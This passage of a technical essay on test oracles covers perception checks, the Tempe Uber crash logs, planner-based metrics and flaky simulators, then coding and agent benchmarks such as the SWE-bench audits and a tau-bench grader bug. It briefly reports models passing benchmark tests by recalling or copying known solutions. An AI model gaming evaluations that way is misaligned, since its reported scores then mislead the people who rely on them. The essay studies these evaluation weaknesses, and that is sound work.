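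Hekmatnejad and colleagues also ran their checks on human labels, treating them as detector output, and found inconsistent labels in public driving datasets. Checking a recording against an unrestricted formula can take impractically long, so they identify a part of the logic whose formulas can be checked in a manageable time.

Physical limits need a tolerance for measurement error. Suppose no pedestrian runs faster than v = 10 metres per second and each measured position may be wrong by up to e = 0.5 metres. Two positions of the same person, taken a time Δt apart, must then satisfy

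distance ≤ v × Δt + 2e

For frames 0.04 seconds apart, the limit is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres, most of it an allowance for measurement error. A false jump of 1.3 metres therefore passes, although it implies a speed of more than 30 metres per second. Over a full second the limit is 11 metres, and measurement error matters much less. But the monitor then has to identify the same person in both frames, and a wrong match between two people in a crowd will look like impossibly fast movement.

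### Model assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the assertion from ordinary programming, where it is a line of code that reports when something supposedly impossible has happened. A model assertion is a function, written in code instead of as a formula, that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score. A score of zero means that the assertion abstains, which is "no verdict" rather than "pass".

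They wrote six assertions, none longer than 60 lines including helper functions. For each one they picked 50 flagged cases at random and checked by hand whether the model was really wrong:

| Assertion | What it flags | Real model errors out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| news | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within one scene of TV news | 50 |
| ECG | A heart-rhythm class changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 50 |
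| flicker | A vehicle briefly vanishes from a video | 48 |
| appear | A vehicle shows up only briefly | 44 |
| multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 50 |
| agree | Boxes from lidar and camera don't match | 49 |

Altogether, 291 of the 300 flagged cases (97%) were real errors. The eight false alarms from "flicker" and "appear" were caused by mistakes in the code that links boxes from frame to frame. These results are very good for such simple checks, though the researchers' contacts already knew that the 50 hours of TV footage were problematic. A check with no false alarms in a sample of 50 could also still be wrong in about 6% of all the cases it flags.

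Some of the errors had higher confidence than 94% of the detector's boxes, so a monitor that flags only low confidence would have missed them.

The 97% figure covers only flagged cases, so it doesn't measure how many errors the assertions missed. A smaller test gives some idea of that number. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 frames of a traffic video from Scale AI, a labelling company, and checked all 469 boxes by hand. The class was wrong in 32 boxes, and an assertion that an object must keep its class from frame to frame caught 4 of them. In most of the other 28, the object presumably either had the same wrong class in every frame or appeared in only one frame.

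Rules about time also need frames close together, and the researchers found the two per second in nuScenes too few for the flicker assertion.

An assertion can also propose a correction. For instance, if a vehicle's box disappears for one frame, the assertion can propose a box halfway between those in the frames before and after. The researchers used such corrections as labels to retrain their vehicle detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which the flicker assertion had flagged. Average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9. This is better evidence of improvement than a drop in flags would be, because a detector can also stop flickering by never reporting faint vehicles.

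### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's output from its logs. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end:

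| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
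| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Each time the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as an object with no history, and usually assumed she was standing still. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to where she was crossing, because the design did not account for jaywalkers.

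The NTSB gives the probable cause of the crash as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. A better perception test would have addressed only part of this.

### What each oracle would have made of the logs

The implicit oracle, which checks for program crashes and error messages, would have found nothing, because the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

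The system would also have passed the pedestrian rule from the ten-frame example, because that rule applies only to objects that the system calls pedestrians. The blind detector passed for the same reason. A rule that any detected object must stay detected would not have caught the failure either, since the system never stopped detecting her.

The class rule of Hekmatnejad and colleagues, who cite this crash as a motive for their work, does better. Under this rule, the system had one second to settle on a class. That second ended 4.6 seconds before the impact, when the class was "other". At 4.2 seconds, the class changed to "vehicle", which breaks the rule if "other" counts as a class. Otherwise, the system had already broken the rule by dropping its first class.

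This verdict depends on the monitor linking all the records to one object. TQTL, as the patent defines it, assumes that every object keeps one identity number throughout. In Tempe, the system treated the lidar's first detection as a new object. If it had also issued a new number at every change of class, each number would have had only one class and the records would have satisfied the rule. A monitor for this kind of fault has to use its own code to link objects by position, as the flicker assertion does.

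The system's predictions can also be checked without labels, because the next second of the recording shows whether they came true. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before the impact, the system predicted that the pedestrian would stay where she was. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about 1.4 metres in that time. A rule that an object predicted to be static must still be within half a metre of its original position a second later would have failed 4.2 seconds before the impact, however the system classified her. The rule would also fail whenever someone standing at the kerb starts to walk, so it is more useful for counting bad predictions over many hours than for judging a single one.

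Human labels would have been the simplest oracle. An annotator would have labeled her a pedestrian in every frame. A comparison that required the right class would then have counted a miss each time, while one that ignored the class would have counted a hit from 5.6 seconds before impact onwards. But labels could have exposed the fault before the crash only if the test set included people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, so such scenes can't have been hard to find.

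Comparing redundant sensors would have given some warning, since radar first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle and lidar then classified her as an unknown object. Altering the camera images would probably have revealed little about classifications that came from lidar. A second camera-based detector could have helped only in about the last two seconds before the impact, when she becomes visible in the car's video. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) tested several detectors on dash-cam footage that Uber released, but the NTSB found that people at the site could see considerably better at night than its own review of a recording from the car had suggested.

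Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. The new version also allowed for jaywalkers and handled emergencies differently, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

If these checks run in the car, its designers have to decide what it should do when one fails. At 25 frames per second, a check that wrongly fails one frame in 100,000 gives a false alarm about every 67 minutes, and braking hard each time would be dangerous. Uber feared false alarms, so its system waited for one second after recognising an emergency before it would brake. In Tempe, that second began 1.2 seconds before the impact. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in needless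 hard braking, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop.

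## Judging perception errors by their effect on driving

Suppose a woman is standing half a metre inside the car's lane, but the detector places her a metre to the side, on the pavement. Under a 2-metre matching rule, this detection counts as a true positive, yet the car may not brake for her. If the detector also misses a man in a park 60 metres from the road, the miss counts as a false negative under the same rule, even though it doesn't affect the drive.

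*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) describes a similar pair of errors, in which a detector misses either a distant parked car that covers only a few pixels or a car braking hard just ahead. Average precision treats the two misses as equally bad. A team that cares about crashes would prefer an oracle that judges each error by what the self-driving car does as a result.

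Testers could try to write the labelling instructions so that every miss is a potential cause of an accident. But Hoss thinks a full list of the conditions for safe driving on public roads is probably impossible. The methods below approximate this goal by selecting the people who matter to the car's driving, comparing the car's plans, or letting the whole car drive.

### Who the car could reach

A relevance rule restricts the count to people whom the car could hit soon. The simplest one assumes that the car and the pedestrian head straight for each other at constant speed. If the car's speed is v, the pedestrian's speed is w and the horizon is T seconds, a pedestrian at distance d is relevant if

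d ≤ (v + w) × T

Over 3 seconds, a car at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres and a pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second covers 6. If they start 60 metres apart, they cannot collide in that time, because together they cover only 36 metres, so a detector may miss the pedestrian without penalty. If the car drives at 15 metres per second and the pedestrian runs at 5, they cover 45 and 15 metres and could just collide.

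| Car (m/s) | Pedestrian (m/s) | Horizon (s) | Reach (m) | Pedestrian 60 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 36 | ignored |
| 15 | 2 | 3 | 51 | ignored |
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 60 | counts |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 60 | counts |

The image and the detector's output are the same in all four rows. The car can measure its own speed, but somebody has to choose the pedestrian's top speed and the time horizon.

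Braking distances can help set the horizon. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second starts braking after a one-second reaction time and, on packed snow, slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. It needs 15 + 15²/(2 × 2.5) = 60 metres to stop. The rule in the second row excludes everyone more than 51 metres away, including a woman standing in the lane 55 metres ahead, whom the car can no longer avoid hitting by braking. The same horizon is long enough on dry asphalt.

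The rule can also include too many people. A man 20 metres behind a car that is driving away at 10 metres per second is "within reach", even though he could never catch up with it. And the rule needs a procedure for people near the limit. If the reference label puts a pedestrian 35.5 metres away and the detector puts her at 36.5 metres, a strict cut-off of 36 metres removes the detection but keeps the label, so she is counted as missed. Hoss describes this problem for test areas in general and suggests that an oracle could still accept a match with an object just outside the area.

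### Giving dangerous misses more weight

Suppose two detectors each miss 10 of the same 100 pedestrians, 20 of whom are close enough for the car to hit. Both detectors have a recall of 90%. If all of detector A's misses are among those 20 and none of detector B's are, A finds only half of the pedestrians the car could hit, while B finds all of them.

A yes-or-no rule treats all relevant people alike, so some researchers use a graded measure of danger. In 2021, Lyssenko and colleagues used a score for pedestrian detectors that depends on distance. In 2022, they used the time to collision, calculated for the most dangerous way the pedestrian might move. In the head-on case, this time is d/(v + w), which gives 5 seconds for the pedestrian in the table's first row and 3 seconds for her in the third. A tester can then look for frames where the time to collision is short and the detection is poor.

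Topan and colleagues (2022) calculate a safety zone that accounts for the ability of both the car and the other road user to react. If a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a person standing 30 metres ahead, the time to collision is 3 seconds, so she falls under a rule that covers everyone within 3 seconds of a collision. But a car that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops within 20 metres, so it could overlook her for almost another second and still avoid her. A safety zone that assumes such braking could therefore leave her out.

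That makes the zone more precise than a distance limit but also more dependent on its assumptions. If the brakes are worn or the road is icy, people outside the zone may be in danger. A distance limit is cruder, but anyone can see which people it covers.

### Comparing two plans

To avoid writing relevance rules by hand, Philion and colleagues trained a planner, a neural network that predicts where a car will go next, on 1.2 million recorded car paths from nuScenes. The planner receives a map and the boxes of all objects from the past two seconds. For each quarter of a second over about the next four seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre cell of a square 77 metres wide.

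To score a detector A, they run the planner twice, once with the reference objects o* and once with the objects that A found in the sensor data s. The score, which they call planning KL-divergence or PKL, is the difference between the two sets of predictions, added up over the time steps:

PKL(A) = Σ D( p(x | o*) ‖ p(x | A(s)) )

Here x is the car's position at one time step, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

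D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

If the detector's list is perfect, the two plans are identical and PKL is zero. Higher values are worse.

A made-up planner with only two possible positions, "stopped before the crossing" and "past the crossing", shows how this works for a single time step:

| Detector's error | Plan from the true objects (stopped / past) | Plan from the detected objects | D |
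|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a man in the park | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 |
| Misses a child on the crossing | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Reports a person on an empty crossing | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.36 |

The man in the park doesn't affect the score, even though the formula has no rule about distance. But the needless stop in the last row scores worse than driving at the child, because the formula measures how much the plan changed, not how much harm the change would do. In the real experiment, most of the errors that PKL ranked as worst for MEGVII, at the time one of the best 3D detectors, involved detecting an object close to the car that wasn't there. In the worst case, a false detection made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards, and the planner expected the car to stop. Such errors can be dangerous, but a team mainly worried about running people over might rank them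 differently.

Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and direction. They deleted five vehicles per scene from a perfect list of detections and varied which five. The nuScenes score stayed about the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow, but PKL got worse when they were nearer or faster.

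They then asked paid online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. In 730 answers about 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time. The researchers had picked scenes where PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed, so the figure doesn't show how often people would agree with PKL overall. Some workers also misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object", although the animations showed only detection errors. The study also compares PKL with people's impression of danger in two-second clips, not with how often a car with those errors would crash.

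### What the planner overlooks

A planner-based score can only penalise errors that the planner reacts to. The planner used by Philion and colleagues takes eight input layers, three for the map and five for the objects' positions at five moments, and none for the objects' classes. A detector that labelled every pedestrian a parked car would therefore get the same score as one that produced the same boxes with the right classes.

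A more serious case is an unsafe planner. Suppose it is designed, somewhat like Uber's system in Tempe, as if nobody crosses the road outside a crosswalk. It then plans the same path whether or not the detector reports a woman at the roadside with her bicycle, so missing her does not lower the detector's score. The same holds for any other perception error that the planner would ignore.

Philion and colleagues report that their planner's most probable cell was correct only 19% of the time and was on average 1.27 metres from the car's true position. They point out that the frame on which MEGVII scored best included several false detections of pedestrians, which didn't matter because the car was waiting at a traffic light. They accept that a robot taxi needs to detect people on the pavement accurately, and offer PKL as an addition to other scores.

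*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), a later proposal that also measures how a planner reacts to perception errors, states that someone must first verify the planner on benchmarks, in simulation or on the road. It also states that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. A company that replaces its planner must therefore rescore its old detectors before it can tell whether a new detector is better.

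Hoss cites work by Schreier and colleagues which found that scores built on true positives, false positives and false negatives still predicted driving performance best. This makes these conditions harder to accept, and it means testers shouldn't rely on planner-based scores alone. The finding may not hold for every planner, but the work tested the important claim, that planner-based scores predict driving better than ordinary ones, which the survey of online workers did not.

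To simplify their derivation, Philion and colleagues also assume that the car receives no new observations during the planned seconds and that nobody reacts to anybody else. In traffic, a detector that misses a child in one frame may find her in the next, while the car can still brake, so judging the effect of the miss requires letting the car drive.

### Oracles for the whole vehicle

In a closed-loop simulation, the oracle can examine the drive instead of the list of objects. The simulator CARLA comes with a set of such checks. The car must not

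- hit pedestrians, other vehicles or fixed objects,
- run a red light or a stop sign,
- leave its lane or its route,
- drive much more slowly than the traffic, or block it,
- fail to give way to emergency vehicles.

A program can check all of this because the simulator records the position of every object, so it can detect a collision without defining "pedestrian" in pixels. The checks still contain thresholds. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), an emergency-braking test fails if the car comes within 1 metre of a crossing pedestrian while still moving, and a test with a car cutting in fails if the time to collision falls below 0.5 seconds. Some judgements about driving are harder to write as rules. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that developers of self-driving software rely heavily on experts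 to decide whether a test went well, and that these experts' verdicts can be subjective.

A bigger weakness is that a collision check misses perception errors that happen not to cause a collision. Suppose a car drives past a parked van in 1,000 simulations, and in 50 of them the detector fails to report a child behind the van in time. If the child steps into the road in one of every ten drives, regardless of what the detector does, the collision check detects the fault in about 5 drives and misses it in the other 45. The tester can find the missed faults by also comparing the detector's output with the simulator's labels, but the collision check was supposed to replace that comparison.

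A collision also doesn't show which component was at fault. The detector may have found the child in every frame while the planner braked too late. To find out, testers can repeat the drive and give the planner the true list of objects. If the car then stops in time, perception probably contributed to the crash.

Tests of the perception output measure things that a drive does not. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, cite a framework from the US road-safety agency NHTSA that lists some of them: at what range the car detects obstacles, whether it classifies them correctly, and whether it gets their position and size right. A car that detects pedestrians only within 25 metres passes every test at low speed, and its short range shows up only in tests at higher speeds. Hoss and colleagues add that road tests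 remain essential because real sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

### When the same test passes and fails

Repeating a drive to find the cause of a crash works only if the simulator gives the same result each time. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with the same software and scenario. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) shows two runs that start from the same scene, with a cyclist ahead of the car. The car avoids the cyclist in one run and hits the bicycle in the other.

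They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four combinations of simulator and driving system, and 100 for a fifth that took longer to run. They ran every test ten times. These are the shares of tests whose verdict changed, for the four combinations with other traffic:

| Requirement | CARLA, simple controller | CARLA, Pylot | CARLA, Transfuser | BeamNG, built-in driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6.0% | 1.2% | 40% | 66.9% |
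| Keep clear of other vehicles | 6.6% | 6.4% | 4% | 74.4% |
| Keep clear of the pavement and fixed objects | 16.3% | 0% | 0% | 32.8% |
| Reach the destination in time | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 22.7% |

Pylot and Transfuser both use neural networks to interpret sensor data. In the fifth combination, a car only had to stay in its lane on an otherwise empty road, and 0.9% of the tests were flaky. The pedestrians in these experiments stood still on the pavement, so the results don't show how reliably a simulator repeats a scene where a child runs into the road.

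Flaky results can make one testing method look better than another. When Amini and colleagues ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, a simple random search found between 12 and 888 more failures than when they ran each test once, depending on the combination and the requirement.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a stricter definition, counting a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any rule changed over ten runs. In CARLA, with a driving system that uses a camera and lidar, 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. The share whose pass-or-fail verdict changed could be lower, because a scenario that failed all ten runs would still count as flaky if it had one collision in some runs and two in others. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with no pedestrians, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios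 were flaky. The driving systems and scenarios also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the simulator.

In nearly all the CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up the scene. These tiny differences then grew. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a lighter one. This version of CARLA also has a known fault in its collision detection, so some of the changes in verdict may have come from the oracle itself.

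The 2022 study of test selection found 1% to 5% of its tests flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and removed them from its dataset. Removing them is convenient for training a classifier but risky for judging safety, because a near miss can pass in one run and fail in another. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events in only one, where the streets disappeared, leaving the car in mid-air. In the other 39, the car behaved erratically or the runs differed in small and plausible ways. The researchers recommend discarding only tests with physically impossible events.

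A failure rate is a more informative verdict. If a scenario ends in a crash in 5% of runs, the probability that ten runs all pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, the tester needs 59 runs. A Transfuser run takes 12 minutes on average, so 59 runs of one scenario take almost 12 hours.

### Asking a second simulator

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in two simulators, on the assumption that a verdict is less likely to be flaky when both agree on it. This applies the pseudo-oracle idea to the simulated world instead of the detector.

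Sorokin and colleagues compared the verdicts of a detailed and a simple simulator on 592 scenarios. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Almost all of the matches were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Each simulator confirmed between 6.5% and 25.4% of the failures reported by the other, depending on the simulator and the driving system, so a tester who trusted only shared failures would discard most of the failures that either simulator reported.

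The simulators gave different results partly because they tested different parts of the driving system, Autoware Mini. The detailed simulator generated lidar data that the car's software had to interpret. The simple one gave the planner the true positions of all obstacles, so no perception error could occur. When the team used the simple simulator to search for dangerous cut-ins, it ran 3,675 tests and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. A search in the detailed simulator alone found 772 failures in 1,920 tests. The simple simulator also used cruder vehicle physics, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two differences. Still, a team testing its pedestrian detector has to check that the detector is running in the simulation.

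### Choices that replace the missing definition

None of these methods requires a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, but most still need someone to label the pedestrians. On recordings from real roads, relevance rules and PKL depend on annotators, and if the annotators overlook a child, the "true" plan doesn't account for the child either. Only simulated driving avoids this dependence, because the simulator's makers have already specified which figures are people and how they walk.

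With these methods, testers no longer need to treat all errors alike, but they must choose a planner, a horizon and a measure of harm. The horizon is the easiest of the three to justify because engineers can derive it from braking distances, as the developers of the SMIRK braking system did, and another engineer can check the calculation. A planner is harder to justify because it also needs testing, which requires another oracle.

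No measurement can settle how to weigh different harms. Suppose that on the same recordings, detector A misses one relevant pedestrian and causes 50 needless hard stops, while B misses nobody and causes 200. If a miss counts as much as 100 needless stops, A scores 150 and B scores 200, where lower is better, so A is better. If a miss counts as much as 1,000, A scores 1,050 and B is better. PKL also weighs harms against each other, but nobody chose its weights, which result from the planner's probabilities.

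If a team's rule sets the top speed of pedestrians at 2 metres per second, its test excludes some running children, but a reviewer can find that figure in the rule and object to it. It would be much harder for the reviewer to notice that the recorded traffic used to train a planner contained few examples of children running into the road.

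## Judging text, code and agent actions that can be right in many ways

A traveller asks an airline's automated agent, a language model that can operate the airline's booking software, to move a Monday flight to Tuesday morning. The agent changes the booking and replies that the flight now leaves at 9:40 on Tuesday. Most people could tell at once whether the agent did what the traveller asked, but nobody could list every acceptable reply. A reply with ten places where any of five wordings would do has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, acceptable versions.

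Let A(x) be the set of acceptable outputs for an input x. For a sorting routine, A(x) contains a single list. For the pedestrian detector, A(x) is nearly as small, because the detector has to report where the people on the street actually are. Its correct output is hard to specify because "pedestrian" is vague. For text and code, it can be clear whether any given output is acceptable, but A(x) is far too large to write down.

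An input x can have many correct outputs, which form a set A(x). The oracle passes a set P(x), which ideally resembles A(x). It raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct output and misses a failure when it passes an incorrect one. Testers mostly use reference answers, executable tests, written rubrics or model judges to decide which outputs pass.

### Comparing with a reference answer

The cheapest method is to have a person write one good answer, and then let a program measure how similar each output is to it and pass everything above a threshold. A simple score counts shared words:

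score = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the output + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "Your flight now leaves at 9:40 on Tuesday", which has eight words.

| Reply | Correct? | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your flight now leaves at 9:40 on Thursday | no | 7 | 0.88 |
| You are booked for Tuesday, departing 9:40 | yes | 2 | 0.27 |

Any threshold low enough to pass the correct reply also passes the wrong one. Writing more reference answers helps a little, but a few dozen is a tiny fraction of ten million. Some scoring methods use a neural network to compare meanings instead of words. They would probably give the correct reply a higher score, but they may not give the wrong one a much lower score, since "Tuesday" and "Thursday" occur in very similar sentences.

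A stricter variant requires certain strings to appear in the reply, such as "9:40". This check fails an agent that writes "twenty to ten" and passes one that writes "I could not get you onto the 9:40". Reference answers work best when A(x), the set of acceptable outputs, is small, such as when the output is a number or a date.

### Running the code

Two correct programs can have almost no lines in common, so comparing their text is a poor test. An executable test instead runs a program on an input and checks the result, so it passes every program that behaves correctly on that input, however it is written. It can also pass programs that fail on other inputs. For example, a function that identifies leap years by checking only for divisibility by 4 is right for 2023 and 2024 but wrong for 1900, so only a test with a year like 1900 catches the error.

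SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses tests to grade repairs of real software. Each problem is an issue that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer resolved. A model receives the report and the old code, and writes its own change (a "patch"). The benchmark then runs tests that the model was not shown. Some of them failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, and the others are older tests that should still pass.

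The developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix. When used as oracles for every possible fix, they accept some incorrect ones and reject some correct ones.

### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that OpenAI published in 2024. To remove unfair problems, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many unfair problems remained after that review. The company had at least six software engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem that an engineer flagged.

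At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. OpenAI's summary describes all of these as tests that reject correct solutions, while its detailed account also counts faulty problem descriptions. The two are hard to separate, because whether a test is fair depends on what the description asked for:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and enforced one way of writing the solution. One problem asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different name fails before the tests check what it does.
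- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things the description left out. One developer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description covers one of them, and the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and an unfair test is one reason a model fails. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the share of faulty problems would be 82 out of 500, or 16%. The selection is also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, since those would mostly be among the problems that o3 solved. Rechecking only the images where a model disagrees with the label has the same weakness.

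Some models can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter. All the frontier models that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, so a test with an unguessable requirement measures whether the model has seen the answer.

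OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew that advice later in the year. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

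The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed some from memory or by a lucky guess, and others because their tests check too little. The engineers judged that tests checking too little were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

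OpenAI ran both audits, and a company that sells coding models has an interest in blaming failures on the tests. But the second audit contradicted the company's own advice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers some outside support. It describes one person's audit of the full set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range is lower than OpenAI's, but it leaves out tasks whose tests are too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Tests of the code's behaviour would not catch this, because a copied solution is correct code.

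### Wrong patches that pass

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong have tended to rise as researchers checked more carefully. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study that found an average of 7.8% across three systems, and another that checked 251 patches from a single system by hand and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. Some wrong patches passed because the benchmark ran only the test files that the original developer had changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that leaving out the other test files noticeably inflated the results, but it also found wrong patches that passed every test the developers had written.

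*UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and identified 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first added tests for lines of code that the existing tests never ran. A language model then made subtly wrong versions of the correct patch that still passed every test, and *SWE-ABS* added a new test to catch each one. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

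Their main example shows why this figure is open to argument. An issue asks for a change in how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test uses the password "secret". The new test uses a password that is not text, such as a whole number, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the number to text first. Yu and colleagues call those patches wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so an engineer on OpenAI's audit might have called the new test too wide. The system includes a step that loosens tests which reject correct alternatives, but three language models decide by majority vote which alternatives are correct.

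Language models that write whole tests from a problem statement face a harder task, because they must also supply the expected output. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) checked two small models on 114 programming-contest problems, using only inputs on which three accepted programs gave the same output. One model's expected output matched that output 28% of the time and the other's 50%, so a correct program would probably have failed at least half of such tests.

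### A grader that changed the data it graded

The natural way to test the airline's agent is to check the booking database. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in a shop and an airline, does this, with a second language model playing the customer. Afterwards the oracle performs a reference list of actions on a fresh copy of the data and checks whether the agent left the database in the same state. It also checks that the reply contains certain strings. The agent can reach the right state through any sequence of actions, but if the reference books the earlier of two morning flights, an agent that books the later one fails, even if the traveller would have been happy with either.

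Such an oracle is itself a program and can have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) tests one by deliberately putting faults into it. The study uses eight checks. Five concern the data. For example, grading an episode must not alter the database, and grading it twice must give the same verdict. The other three use episodes with known verdicts. An agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an answer that uses an accepted alternative spelling of a required string must also pass.

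Chen then built 21 faulty versions of the oracle, covering seven kinds of fault, such as always returning a pass or ignoring the database. Each was run on the shop tasks, the airline tasks and a small artificial domain, for 63 combinations in total. In 57, the faulty version demonstrably behaved differently from the sound one. The checks caught 54 of the 57 and raised no false alarm on the sound version. All three misses involved the same fault, an oracle that hides its own errors. One check was supposed to provoke an error, but no error appeared, so it recorded "not applicable". Because Chen wrote all the faulty versions, 54 out of 57 does not measure how often the checks would catch unknown bugs.

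The method also revealed a real fault. τ-bench's oracle works out the right final state by resetting the database and performing the reference actions on it, and it never restores the agent's version. Its own verdict is still correct because it reads the agent's result first. But Chen's software graded each episode again after the session had ended. By then it was comparing the reference solution with itself, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

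Chen corrected the grading by replaying the recorded actions of all 4,320 episodes on a clean database, which lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had scored highest before the correction, fell from 98.0% to about 64%, while Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% and took first place. The grading error came from Chen's own set-up and does not occur when τ-bench is run with its original program. Chen does not claim that published τ-bench results are too high. The checks could not be applied to a second benchmark because outside software could not reconstruct the correct final state there.

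### Written rubrics

Some qualities of an answer are hard to test by running anything. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points, that a grader applies to each output. For the airline's agent it might be:

- the booking is for Tuesday morning (2 points),
- the reply gives the new departure time (1 point),
- the agent mentioned any extra charge before making the change (1 point).

A rubric is a partial specification in ordinary language, and it doesn't restrict the wording of the reply. It misses every failure its writer didn't anticipate. For example, an agent that meets all three criteria but also promises a free upgrade that doesn't exist gets full marks. A rubric also gives false alarms when a criterion doesn't fit the case, such as when the traveller has already said price doesn't matter.

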